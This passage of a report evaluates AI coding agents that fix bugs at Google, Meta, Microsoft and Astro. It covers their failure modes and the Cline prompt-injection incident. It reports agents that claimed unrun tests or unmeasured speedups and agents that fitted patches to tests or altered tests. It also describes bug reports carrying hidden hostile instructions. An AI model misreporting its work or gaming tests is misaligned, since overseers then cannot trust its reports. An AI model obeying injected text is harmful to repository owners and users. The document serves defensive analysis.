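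This is partly because the experts looked at every fix, while developers never opened 78% of theirs. If two thirds of the fixes shown in production were also correct, developers received nearly 200,000 correct fixes and applied at most one in seven of them. Some developers previewed a fix and then typed it themselves. One told the researchers that FlowAgent had diagnosed a failure correctly, but only after the developer had spent the day tracking it down by hand.

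FlowAgent takes a median of 9.85 minutes to find a fix. Ziftci and colleagues compare this favorably with the 27 minutes that the median developer takes to make an edit, but a quarter of developers make an edit within 7 minutes, before the typical fix is ready. About 30% of the fixes FlowAgent found were obsolete before it could show them.

The 67% figure is also a weaker measure of the agent's chance of success than it seems. Ziftci and colleagues describe the other 64 fixes as wrong or not quite right, which implies that the experts had a fix to judge for all 195 failures. In production, the agent found a fix for only 54% of the changes it attempted. If 67% of those fixes were correct, it succeeded in about 36% of its attempts. The experts didn't own the code, so they may have approved fixes that its owners would have rejected.

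The paper doesn't report how many applied fixes were merged into the shared code, and a developer may rewrite a fix after applying it.

FlowAgent uses many tokens per applied fix because developers apply few of the fixes it proposes. It has used 643 billion tokens in total and about 424,000 per run, which implies roughly 1.5 million runs. One change can account for several runs because it can fail its tests several times. The total averages about 53 runs, or 22 million tokens, for every change on which a developer applied a fix.

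### Meta: failing tests in merged code

Meta gradually extended its Engineering Agent, which works on code that has already merged, to all the test-failure tasks that its bot files. From February 1 to April 30, 2025, the agent published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, or 25.5% of those published and 31.5% of those reviewed.

Each of these patches had made its test pass and had satisfied the LLM judge and CI, so engineers were rejecting or ignoring most of the patches that passed the automated checks. However, the counts include only published patches. Maddila and colleagues don't report how many failures the agent attempted or how many patches the checks discarded, so nobody outside Meta can work out what share of failures it fixed.

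They suggest that more reviewers might have raised the merge rate, since 304 patches received no review. If engineers had merged all of them, the rate would have been 45%. They also treat the share of patches reviewed as a sign of quality, but a review can be a single comment. Meta worked with other teams to set up incentives for reviewing AI-written code, which could raise that share without improving the patches.

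Some rejected patches were useful, although the merge rate counts them as failures. Engineers told Meta that an incorrect patch sometimes led them to the right file, where they wrote their own fix. Other engineers merged patches they considered imperfect, which count as successes, because the patches still improved the code.

### Microsoft: tasks that engineers chose

The merge rate is much higher in dotnet/runtime, the open-source repository for the core of Microsoft's .NET programming platform, but people choose what the agent works on there. Microsoft (2026) analyzes 878 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot coding agent opened in the repository between May 19, 2025 and March 22, 2026. A maintainer started each one by assigning the agent an issue from the backlog or describing a task directly. Only 317 of the pull requests (36%) were bug fixes. The rest included tests, cleanup and new features.

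By the end of the period, maintainers had merged 535 of the agent's pull requests, 253 had been closed without a merge, and 90 were still open. Of the 788 with a decision, 67.9% were merged, compared with 87.1% of those from Microsoft staff and 79.7% of those from outside contributors. Across this and six other Microsoft repositories, the agent's merge rate was 68.6%, ranging from 64.8% to 79.7% by repository.

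The agent's merge rate was 84.7% for removing old code, 75.6% for tests, 69.4% for bug fixes, 64.5% for new features and 54.5% for performance work, where it often claimed improvements it hadn't measured. Small changes were merged most often, at 80% for those of 1 to 10 lines compared with 64% for those of 101 to 500. The rate rose again to 71.9% for changes of more than 1,000 lines, which Microsoft attributes to large but mechanical jobs. The overall rate would be 73.1% without the 56 closed pull requests that contained no changes.

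The merge rate was 41.7% in the first month and about 71% in the first three months of 2026. At first, a firewall kept the agent from downloading the packages it needed, so it submitted code it could not build or test. The team opened the firewall and wrote build instructions for the repository. The merge rate was 38.1% for pull requests from before the first of these changes and 69% for later ones. Microsoft concludes that preparation matters more than the model.

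That conclusion is too strong. The percentages imply that the earlier group had only about 21 decided pull requests. The monthly rate was still 58.8% in October 2025, long after the agent could run builds. Over the following months, the team also gained newer models and more experience choosing tasks. The figures do show that an agent that can't build or test its code does badly.

Microsoft warns that its rates depend on which tasks people gave the agent, and that human pull requests involve different kinds of work. When the engineer who wrote the post assigned the agent more than 20 issues one Saturday, he picked ones with a clear problem and a manageable fix, and he added his own diagnosis to at least one. The team usually kept Windows-specific code away from the agent, which ran on Linux and couldn't test it. Engineers also kept more of the work that required difficult judgments. The 19-point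 gap between the agent and Microsoft's staff therefore doesn't measure how the two would compare on the same tasks, and the agent would probably do worse on issues picked at random.

People pushed commits directly to 280 (52%) of the agent's 535 merged pull requests. By comparison, about 10% of merged pull requests by human authors included commits from someone else. The agent's other 255 merged pull requests, 32% of the 788 that were decided, contained only its own commits.

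The merge rate was 86.2% for pull requests with human commits and 55.1% for those without. The human commits are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since engineers had little reason to improve a pull request they planned to close.

Closing a pull request can also be the right outcome. The agent once changed .NET's text-search code to reject an odd pattern, as an issue had requested, and had to alter existing tests to make them pass. The engineer realized from those tests that the old behavior was intentional, so he closed both the pull request and the issue. The closed pull request lowers the merge rate, although it saved him hours of investigation. Another 112 of the 253 closed pull requests expired after 30 days without activity. Leaving those out would raise the merge rate to 79%, but engineers may have ignored some of them because they were poor.

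Microsoft also checked whether maintainers later reverted the merged pull requests. They reverted 3 of the agent's 535 (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%), a difference that could easily be chance. Counting reverts also misses most incomplete fixes. For example, a Microsoft developer reported that a decoder wrongly ran out of room when its input contained spaces. The agent fixed the case he described, and maintainers merged the patch. The developer later found other versions of the same fault, reopened the issue and opened a second pull request. Nobody reverted the first patch, so it counts as a success in both the merge and revert figures.

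### Cloudflare: bug reports from users

Agents now investigate every new bug report for Astro, an open-source framework for building websites. In *How we built a software factory to drive Astro's GitHub issue count*, published by Cloudflare, Phillips describes four agents that work in turn. The first runs the sample project the user supplied to see whether the bug occurs. The second adds logging to find the cause. The third reads the tests, comments and documentation to determine whether the behavior is intended. The fourth turns the user's example into failing tests and writes a fix.

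Each agent starts with only a written report from the previous one. Phillips explains that language models tend to force a fix even when there is no bug, and separating the stages is meant to prevent this. An agent that has spent an hour on a diagnosis could well be less likely to conclude that the software works as designed.

If the agents produce a fix, the system builds a preview release and posts it on the issue with its findings and logs. The user installs and tries the preview, and the system opens a pull request only if the user confirms that it works. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Cuts Astro Github Issues by 85% with AI Agents* describes a July 2026 case in which the person who reported a bug confirmed the agents' fix.

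Having the person with the problem test the solution is a useful check that Google's and Meta's agents lack. But users can test only what they noticed. The shopping customer could install a preview, tap Pay twice, see one charge and approve the patch that only disables the button. Astro had a similar problem when agents kept changing the same condition in the code that updates a page during development. Each change fixed the reported bug but broke something else, because no test covered the condition. The agents stopped changing it after the maintainers added a comment explaining the condition.

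The 85% in InfoQ's headline is the drop in open issues that Phillips described, from over 200 to about 30. It doesn't show how many issues the agents fixed, because the closed issues could also include duplicates, misunderstandings, or bugs that people fixed. If Astro received 300 new issues and closed 470, the total would fall by 170 whether the agents had fixed 400 of the closed issues or 40.

Phillips says the team didn't close old issues automatically or ignore reports, which rules out the easiest ways to lower the number of open issues. He doesn't report how many fixes the agents wrote, how many users confirmed them or how many the maintainers merged. He writes that agents should resolve the vast majority of incoming issues, but presents this as the team's philosophy, not a measurement. The post also promotes Flue, the agent framework that grew out of the project. The fall in open issues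 is good evidence that the maintainers cleared their backlog, but it doesn't show how often the agents were right.

### After the merge

A merged patch may still need repair. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents, including Copilot, in 891 popular open-source repositories. These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and include work other than bug fixes. The researchers compared them with 5,044 merged pull requests by people.

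For about 23% of the agents' pull requests, a later bug fix that edited one of the same files was merged within 30 days. Busy files change often, so many of these fixes had nothing to do with the earlier work. An LLM judge therefore read each pair and decided whether the second pull request corrected something the first had introduced, which reduced the share to 4.5%. A person rechecked 60 of the pairs the judge had accepted and found that 54 were genuine.

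Over the period the two groups shared, 74 of 2,012 merged agent pull requests (3.68%) later needed a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.34%). Within the same repositories, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference was small, at a little over one additional fix per 100 merges.

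The comparison doesn't adjust for the type of task or the size of the change. People may have given agents work that was more likely to need correction, which would account for part of the gap, or kept harder tasks for themselves, which would make the agents look better than they are. Agents also opened about 70% of the fixes to their own work, and part of the gap may arise because developers who can get a new patch in minutes merge earlier and correct mistakes afterwards.

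Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also regard their rates as minimums, because they could not count a fix that came after 30 days or changed different files. If the shop merged the patch that disables the Pay button and repaired the server a week later, they would not link the repair to the patch, because the two changes are in different files.

A high number of commits in a pull request was a warning sign visible before the merge. Among pull requests in the same repository that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. A patch that needs many corrections before anyone accepts it may well have more mistakes left in it.

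### Comparing the results

| System | Input | Period | Who chose the tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FlowAgent | Failing tests in unmerged changes | Since October 2025 | Automatic, after filters | Developers applied 28,554 of 295,508 fixes shown (9.7%) |
| Meta's Engineering Agent | Failing tests in merged code | February to April 2025 | Automatic | Engineers merged 405 of 1,589 patches published (25.5%) |
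| Copilot in dotnet/runtime | Mixed tasks, 36% of them bug fixes | May 2025 to March 2026 | Maintainers | Maintainers merged 535 of 788 decided pull requests (67.9%) |
| Astro's agents | Bug reports from users | Several months to mid-2026 | Automatic | Open issues fell from over 200 to about 30, with no count of fixes |
| Five agents in popular repositories | Mixed tasks | December 2024 to June 2025 | Developers in each project | 74 of 2,012 merged pull requests needed a later fix (3.68%), against 2.34% for people |

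The order of the first three rows, with Microsoft's agent at the top and Google's at the bottom, can change with the denominator. Meta does better than Google as a share of all the fixes that engineers could have looked at (25.5% against 9.7%), but Google does better as a share of the fixes that they did look at (43.9% of previewed fixes against 31.5% of reviewed ones). The second comparison is loose, because a preview takes one click and a review requires a comment or a decision. Maddila and colleagues also compare Meta's 25.5% with the 21% to 22% of code suggestions that programmers accept as they type, though accepting a line of code is a much smaller decision than merging a patch.

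The choice of bugs can affect the merge rate more than the choice of agent. Suppose an agent produces an acceptable patch for 90% of easy bugs and 10% of hard ones. If engineers give it 80 easy bugs and 20 hard ones, they will merge 74 of its 100 patches. If it automatically receives 20 easy bugs and 80 hard ones, they will merge 26. The same agent's merge rate differs by 48 percentage points, roughly the gap between Microsoft's rate and Meta's.

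Engineers also had different alternatives to merging an agent's patch. A Google developer with a failing test has just written the code and can often fix it faster than she can read the patch. In dotnet/runtime, a fifth of the issues behind the agent's pull requests were more than two years old, and without the agent's patch those issues would usually have stayed unfixed.

A merge rate is most useful for tracking one system over time, and then only if the tasks stay similar. To compare two agents, a company would have to give both the same random sample of bugs, hide from reviewers which agent wrote each patch, and count later repairs as well as merges. None of these companies has published such a test.

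## How proposed fixes go wrong

*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 pull requests in which coding agents tried to fix problems in GitHub projects, and lists 12 causes for those closed without merging. Some of the fixes failed tests or were incomplete. Others had timing or workflow problems, which can keep even a correct patch from being merged, so merge rates alone don't show why engineers turned a patch down.

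Maddila and colleagues sorted 100 comments from engineers by theme to look for the causes of faulty fixes from Meta's agent, which works on failing tests. They changed the system in response to some of the comments.

| Theme | Comments | What Meta changed |
|---|---|---|
| Test already fixed, or flaky | 47 | Reruns the test before the agent starts, runs the agent in a more consistent environment, and holds back a patch if an engineer has attached a change to the task |
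| Partly correct but useful | 19 | No change described |
| Ignorant of production | 11 | No change described |
| Positive | 8 | None needed |
| Wrong choice between changing the code and changing the test | 6 | Added a check for patches that undo the earlier change, and a setting that lets the agent edit some tests |
| No suitable reviewer | 6 | Rewrote patch titles and descriptions, and set up incentives for reviewing |
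| Missing tools | 3 | Identified further checks that the agent could run while it works |

The comments came from engineers who chose to write, and Maddila and colleagues note that this kind of feedback usually contains more complaints than a random sample would. The counts probably also overrepresent mistakes that are easy to see. An engineer knows at once that a test is already passing, but may merge a patch that hides a deeper bug and never comment on it.

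### Bugs that are no longer there

One Meta engineer wrote that a test was almost certainly flaky, and that the code pattern the agent blamed was not the problem. Engineers can also duplicate the agent's work. Another engineer spent time debugging a failure before discovering that the agent's fix was already in the shared code.

Flaky tests can make an agent's useless patch appear to work. Suppose a test randomly fails 20% of the time. If the agent edits a harmless line after one failure, the next run still has an 80% chance of passing. Meta's rerun would stop the agent in four cases out of five. Requiring five failures in a row would accept this test only about once in 3,000 times, but it would also discard real bugs that depend on timing. For example, a test for the double charge might fail only when the two taps arrive close together.

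Meta's rule about attached changes works only if the engineer attached the change to the task. Rerunning the test on the latest code just before showing anyone the patch would catch fixes that nobody linked.

Old bug reports go out of date too. In dotnet/runtime, Copilot sometimes investigated an issue and found that an unrelated change had already fixed it, so its pull request contained only tests showing the correct behavior. Microsoft says this saves someone an investigation. But a passing test may mean that the agent failed to reproduce the bug, for example because the bug occurs only on Windows and the agent ran on Linux.

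### Patches that hide the symptom

A patch can stop an error without correcting its cause. For example, a shop's nightly export might stop when it reaches an order with two payments. An agent could make the export skip such orders. The export would then finish every night, but the accountant would lose the only sign that the shop was overcharging customers.

Agents that fix a symptom and miss the cause usually do so by adding a null check, which tests whether an object is missing and skips some work if it is. This is the right fix if the object can legitimately be missing, but not if its absence is the bug. The agent in the *MemGovern* example similarly worked around an error and broke rules that other code relied on. Microsoft found that the risk is greater when people report only that something doesn't work.

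A simple filter that rejected every patch that only adds a null check would also reject good patches. Cheng and colleagues analyzed the patches that Google's engineers wrote for null pointer bugs in 2024 and found that 69% added null checks. A patch could fall into several categories, and some of these also corrected the underlying logic. The figure is approximate because a language model assigned the categories, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on only 20 patches.

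A better test checks the code that produced the bad value. For order 5512, it would check that the server never records two payments for a single charge. The agent has to know this rule to write the test, but the accountant reported only that an export had stopped.

### Patches that satisfy only the test

Cheng and colleagues also read failed runs of Google's agent on human-written reports. One main problem was that the agent fitted its fix too closely to its own test, or the test to the fix, so the patch failed the engineers' test. Another was that the agent used up its steps pursuing a wrong explanation of the bug. A test the agent hasn't seen would expose a narrow fix, but someone has to write that test for each new bug.

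An agent can also make a failing test pass by editing the test. This is sometimes the right fix, even though it looks like cheating. In one case, an agent disabled a check in a test, and a Meta engineer at first thought this was a mistake. He then realized the agent was right, because an engineer responding to an incident had disabled the function call that the check was looking for. In another case, the test contained a typo, and the agent changed the main code to match it.

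A ban on editing tests would prevent the first repair and encourage the second mistake. Meta let its agent change some tests to see how this affected the merge rate, but hasn't published the result. A team could run the original test against every patch and show reviewers any edits to the test separately. If the original test fails, someone still has to decide whether the patch or the test is wrong.

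Microsoft warns that Copilot sometimes writes tests that treat an existing bug as the expected behavior. These tests pass until someone fixes the bug, then fail and make the correct fix look like a mistake. Reviewers have a lot of test code to check for this problem, since tests made up about 66% of the lines Copilot added in its merged dotnet/runtime pull requests.

### Undoing the change that exposed the bug

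When a recent change causes a test to fail, undoing the change is often the quickest way to make the test pass. Suppose a shop's app starts resending payment requests after a lost connection, and a test then finds two charges. Removing the resend feature makes the test pass, but the server still accepts a second payment if the customer taps twice.

Engineers at Meta often complained that when a code change broke a test, the agent undid the change when it should have updated the test to match. Meta now compares each patch with the original change and marks a close match as a failure. A patch can still pass this check if it leaves the new code in place but adds a condition that stops it from ever running. The check can also block a good patch, because a team sometimes wants a harmful change undone.

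### Code that production still needs

Eleven of the Meta comments concerned patches that made sense in the code but not in the running system. One patch would have removed a flag that a live program was still using. A flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off, which lets engineers release a feature gradually or disable it in an emergency. Removing a flag that appears unused is normally good practice, and the tests may well still pass if they never use it.

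Before allowing such a deletion, a company could search all its code for the flag's name and check whether any running program has read the flag recently. These checks would probably have caught Meta's case. They would not catch a flag that engineers keep for emergencies, because programs may not read it for months, so someone on the team has to know what it is for.

### Behavior that was intended

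Copilot's unwanted change to .NET, described in the previous section, was meant to reject odd regular expressions (patterns for searching text) such as `^*`, which means repetitions of the start of a line. .NET accepts these patterns deliberately. Copilot's edits were small, clean and in the right places, and the only sign of a problem was that it had also changed existing tests.

A tool could therefore warn reviewers whenever a patch changes what an existing test expects. This warning can't help if nobody wrote a test for the intended behavior. Suppose the shop lets customers pay a deposit for a sofa and the balance on delivery. A patch that makes the server refuse a second payment for any order would break these sales, but if no test covers deposits, CI will pass and the warning will never appear.

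### Poor design judgment

Some tasks have many possible solutions, and the agent picks a bad one or can't settle on a good one. An issue in dotnet/runtime suggested using BCrypt, a cryptography library built into Windows, for an internal function that computes SHA-1 hashes of data that isn't secret.

Copilot's first version was a confusing mix of sections that each applied to only some operating systems. Copilot needed several rounds of feedback before it moved each system's code into its own file, partly because it couldn't test on Windows. The change also made some compiled programs larger, which required more investigation. The pull request was closed after more than 20 commits. Microsoft concludes that the agent struggles with work that requires predicting effects across different systems and ways of building the software.

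An automatic size check could have flagged the larger programs early, and a limit on rounds of feedback would have capped the time lost, but neither would have helped the agent work out what to build. Written instructions help with recurring design mistakes. For example, Copilot often exposed private parts of the code so its tests could reach them, which makes those parts harder to change later. It did this much less after the team added a note discouraging it. But nobody can write a rule in advance for every trade-off, such as whether a Windows library is worth a larger program.

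Microsoft had a language model sort the 253 closed pull requests by why they were closed. It attributed 41 to a wrong approach, 20 to a rejected design and 10 to a task that was too complex for the agent. The design rejections were not all the agent's fault. One pull request went through 55 commits and 81 review comments before it became clear in discussion that the requested feature was undesirable.

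### Claims that the evidence doesn't support

An agent's description of its patch can also be wrong. A Meta engineer complained that the agent had changed an unrelated project and broken its tests, even though it claimed to have rerun those tests successfully. A record of the commands the agent ran would show whether it had rerun the tests, but not whether they were the right ones.

Claims about speed are especially hard to judge from the code. Copilot made such claims without measuring, so the dotnet/runtime team now requires measurements before merging any performance work. Copilot can use a separate program to run the speed comparison on dedicated machines.

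Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, tested such claims. They collected 1,262 pull requests in which six coding agents tried to make open-source software faster or less wasteful, whether or not anyone had reported a bug. The researchers drew 30 rejected pull requests whose descriptions included a measurement, and managed to run 23. For each of the 23, another agent ran the same task three times on the old code and three times on the new code.

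The standard was lenient, since a numerical claim held if the measured improvement was at least half the claimed one. For example, a patch that was supposed to make code three times as fast had to make it only twice as fast. Six of the 23 claims held, four held partly and 13 failed. Of the 13 patches whose claims failed, six made the code slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one didn't contain the change in its description.

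One patch to an add-on for Blender, a 3D graphics program, made a benchmark 57 times slower. The patch's description included before and after timings, but both came from the same version of the code. A reviewer who checked only that the description included measurements would not have noticed the problem.

This was a small pilot, and for 16 of the 23 patches the testing agent had to invent a task, which may not resemble real use. The patches had already been rejected, so they may be worse than average. The researchers separately tested 30 merged patches more thoroughly: 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 improved performance by less than claimed, and 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. The two groups can't be compared directly because they were selected and tested differently.

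Speed tests alone are not enough to judge a fix either. Of the 30 merged patches, 14 changed what the software did on inputs that no test covered. One rejected patch made a terminal program send 75% fewer updates when they came in bursts, but froze the display for four seconds when they came steadily.

Maintainers seldom ask for measurements. Only 3% of the discussions about rejected patches included such a request. Some accepted patches get no scrutiny. The owner of wavesurfer.js, which draws sound waves on web pages, merged a 19-line patch four minutes after opening it through OpenAI's Codex agent. The patch was supposed to save the results of a calculation for reuse, but it never set a value needed to recognize them, so the software kept repeating the calculation for decoded audio.

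### Passing a benchmark and satisfying a maintainer

Public benchmarks count a bug as fixed if the patch passes the tests, so they can miss most of the problems above. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how much this matters. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 patches that agents had produced for human-written reports. The reports came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked. The agents used five models, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

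The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as the baseline, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

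Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the reported problem despite passing the tests. The mix of problems differed by model. For example, GPT-5 had more code quality problems than the Anthropic models.

These results don't rule out that agents can produce acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally respond to feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The reviewers had no CI results, though METR told them that the patches had passed tests. The reviewers were also asked to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

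Benchmark tests can be too strict as well as too weak. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but valid fix may fail. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, then checked this by having them review 31 such patches for 27 issues. Only one issue had a valid patch. If the tests wrongly reject more patches than this small check suggests, the true gap between maintainers and tests is smaller than 24 points.

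### How errors compound

A good patch also depends on the earlier stages. If two bug reports are wrongly merged, the agent may correctly fix the first fault and miss the second. As a hypothetical example, suppose triage is right for 90% of reports, the agent gets the right context for 85%, and it writes the right patch for 50%. If the stages are independent, all three go right for about 38% of reports (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.50).

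In practice, the stages aren't independent, because a vague report makes all of them harder. In the next table, half the reports are clear and half are vague, but the average for each stage is the same as before.

| Reports (invented rates) | Triage right | Context right | Patch right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 95% | 75% | 70% |
| Vague | 82% | 75% | 25% | 15% |
| All | 90% | 85% | 50% | 43% |

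Out of 100 reports, 10 have the wrong triage, 15 the wrong context and 50 the wrong patch. The share of reports with none of these errors depends on how much the errors overlap. It is 25% if no report has more than one error, and 50% if every triage and context error falls on a report whose patch is also wrong. The share rises from 38% to 43% because more of the errors fall on the same reports.

An error in one stage can also cause errors in later ones. If triage sends the double charge to the app team, the agent may search only the app's code and write a patch that disables the button. Later stages sometimes correct earlier errors, as when an agent tries to reproduce a reported bug and finds that the software is working as intended.

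Multiplying the three rates makes sense only if the company measured the 50% rate for patches on reports that already had the right triage and context. If it measured the rate on all incoming reports, the 50% already includes failures that began earlier, and multiplying counts them twice. The company could avoid this by following a random sample of reports from arrival to release and recording where each failure began.

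## Bug reports that carry hostile instructions

The failures described so far were accidents. An outsider can also deliberately write a bug report that makes an agent do something harmful, such as reveal a password or add a security hole to the code. Bug reports suit this kind of prompt injection because almost anyone can file one and the agent has to read it closely.

A language model receives its instructions and the bug report as one stretch of text. The company's prompt might ask it to label the report and suggest a team, and the report comes next. The model usually treats the report as something to analyze, but it can mistake a sentence in the report for an instruction. Older triage programs carried less risk. A misleading report could make a word-counting classifier suggest the wrong developer, but the classifier could not run commands or edit files.

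An engineer may see nothing wrong with a bug report that carries hostile instructions. Microsoft (2026) found injection attempts in public GitHub repositories that used agents from several suppliers. One attacker hid instructions in a part of the report that browsers don't display but agents read. Another disguised them as a feature request, and the agent prepared a change to a documentation site. If someone had merged the change, the site would have stolen the data that keeps visitors logged in. Microsoft believes this attacker was practicing on a copy of a larger project.

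*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports a scan for this weakness in 13,392 workflows that use agents, from 10,792 repositories. A workflow is a set of jobs that GitHub runs automatically, for example when someone files a report. The scan flagged 519 possible weaknesses, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker could exploit 496 of them, or about one for every 27 workflows. This figure excludes any weaknesses the scan missed and doesn't show how many have been attacked.

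### Private trackers

Text from outsiders still gets into a bug tracker that only a company's staff can use. Support staff paste customers' messages into tickets. Logs often record what users type. If a customer of the shopping app puts instructions in the delivery notes and the order crashes the server, an automatic crash report may include those notes. Agents also follow links, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists web pages alongside bug reports as places where attackers can plant instructions. Screenshots can also carry instructions when a model turns them into text, as in Miro's tool.

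A hostile report can also take effect months later, when an agent working on someone else's bug retrieves it as a related report. Checking who filed the new report is therefore not enough. A company would have to treat an agent's run as untrusted whenever any text in it came from outside the company.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. Developers can add it to their code editor or download a command-line version from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to triage reports people filed on GitHub.

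Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by filing a report. By default, the tool Cline used responds only to people who can already change the code, but Cline had turned this restriction off. A November 2025 version of Anthropic's *Security*, part of the tool's documentation, calls turning it off a significant security risk and says it is suitable only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling.

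The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and edit reports but not change the code. However, it could run any command on the machine where it worked. That machine shared stored build files with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions, so someone who controlled the agent could tamper with files that the workflow would later use. The workflow held the credentials for releasing Cline.

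Those credentials were meant for test versions, but they also worked for the versions that ordinary users install. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, explains in *Clinejection* that the registries tie a credential to a publisher or a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the triage agent |
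| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately, and follows up three times over the next five weeks |
| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials, and he alerts Cline |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials |
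| February 17, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses an old npm credential to publish an unauthorized version, 2.3.0 |
| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, and soon afterwards marks 2.3.0 as unsafe to use |

Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that the old credential still worked because someone had deleted the wrong one. The team then checked a management page that listed no active credentials, but the page didn't show the exposed one.

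The only change in version 2.3.0, apart from the version number, was that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Security companies disagree about how serious this was. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, says OpenClaw is dangerous to install secretly because it can run commands and keeps running in the background. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, points out that the release didn't start or set up the background program, and compares the attack to a prank. Plate's reading fits the evidence better, and Cline also considers the harm low. But whoever held the credential could have published almost anything under Cline's name.

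The link to the triage agent is likely but unproven. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the credential. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly builds between January 31 and February 3, and he considers the triage agent the most obvious way in. He ran his own tests on a copy of the repository. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the agent, but offers no record of anyone doing so.

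Many accounts say that developers downloaded the unauthorized version about 4,000 times. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the number to StepSecurity, the security company that published Likhith's post. Likhith doesn't explain how the company counted, and Cline's post-mortem gives no number.

The figure of 4,000 downloads is plausible given Cline's usual download rate. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to February 17, or about 4,650 every eight hours. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes an estimate of 90,000 a week from the security company Socket, or about 4,300 every eight hours. Some of those downloads would have been of older versions, so 4,000 is probably near the upper end of the plausible range. The number of downloads also differs from the number of people affected, because build servers and security scanners download packages too, and one developer may download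 a package several times.

Cline has removed its triage agents and says that any future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands. Its publishing workflows no longer use stored build files. It has also replaced long-lived npm credentials with short-lived ones tied to a particular workflow, and staff now test old credentials to confirm that they no longer work. According to Likhith, earlier releases had already used short-lived credentials. Plate says Cline had adopted this safer method without disabling the old one, so the stolen credential still worked.

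### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Nobody can guarantee that an agent will ignore hostile text, so it is safer to assume that it will sometimes obey. GitHub takes this approach in Agentic Workflows, its product for running agents on a repository. Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which allows a workflow at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside.

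| Agent | Reads outsiders' text | Reaches secrets or private data | Changes things or sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's triage agent | Yes | Yes, through shared build files | Yes |
| A triage agent that only labels public reports | Yes | No | Yes, but only labels |
| A repair agent with private code and internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row describes a convenient set-up for a repair agent, but a company that follows the rule has to give up part of it or split the work into separate jobs.

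Triage is the easiest job to restrict, because an agent can sort reports without changing any code. Agents in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which entered public preview in June (GitHub, 2026), have read-only permission by default. The restriction has to cover every tool. Cline's agent had read-only access to the code but could still run commands. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* warns users of its coding agent not to rely on read-only mode alone to protect secrets.

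An agent can also leak whatever it can read. In July 2026, the security company Noma Labs showed that a polite request in a public report could make an agent in Agentic Workflows copy material from a private repository into a public comment. The Next Web's *GitLost* reports that the researchers think no change to the code can fix this, but Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured. If the owner lets the agent read only the public repository, it has nothing private to copy.

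Keeping passwords and keys away from the agent prevents it from leaking them, and is more reliable than hiding them from only some of its tools. Microsoft found that Anthropic's GitHub tool hid keys from the commands Claude ran but not from its file reader. Anthropic fixed this within a week of the report. GitHub keeps the language model's key outside the agent's container, a sealed-off part of the machine, and a separate program adds the key to each request. A misled agent can't steal that key, though it could still run up a bill by sending requests through the program.

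Each job that needs credentials should have its own. Microsoft recommends one key for each workflow and environment, with only the permissions it needs. In OpenAI's example, one job runs the agent and a second job, with its own permission, posts the result. The credentials must also differ in what they allow. Cline had separate test and production credentials, but they allowed the same things. Hostile instructions can still pass from one job to the next in a written summary, such as the reports Astro's agents give each other. A triage agent could instead pass on only a severity, a team and a report number, although a repair agent would usually need more.

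Restricting the agent to a fixed list of outputs limits the damage further. The shop might let its triage agent only add a label, link two reports or draft a comment. GitHub's system holds the agent's requests until the agent has finished. Ordinary software then rejects any type of action the owner hasn't allowed, enforces a limit such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. Actions that pass these checks can still be wrong. An outsider seeking a bounty from Elastic might get the agent to rate a harmless bug critical, or an attacker might get it to label someone else's security report invalid. Letting the agent label only the report that started the run would prevent the second attack but not the first. Comments are riskier than labels because they can contain anything the agent has read, so a person should review the draft before the customer sees it.

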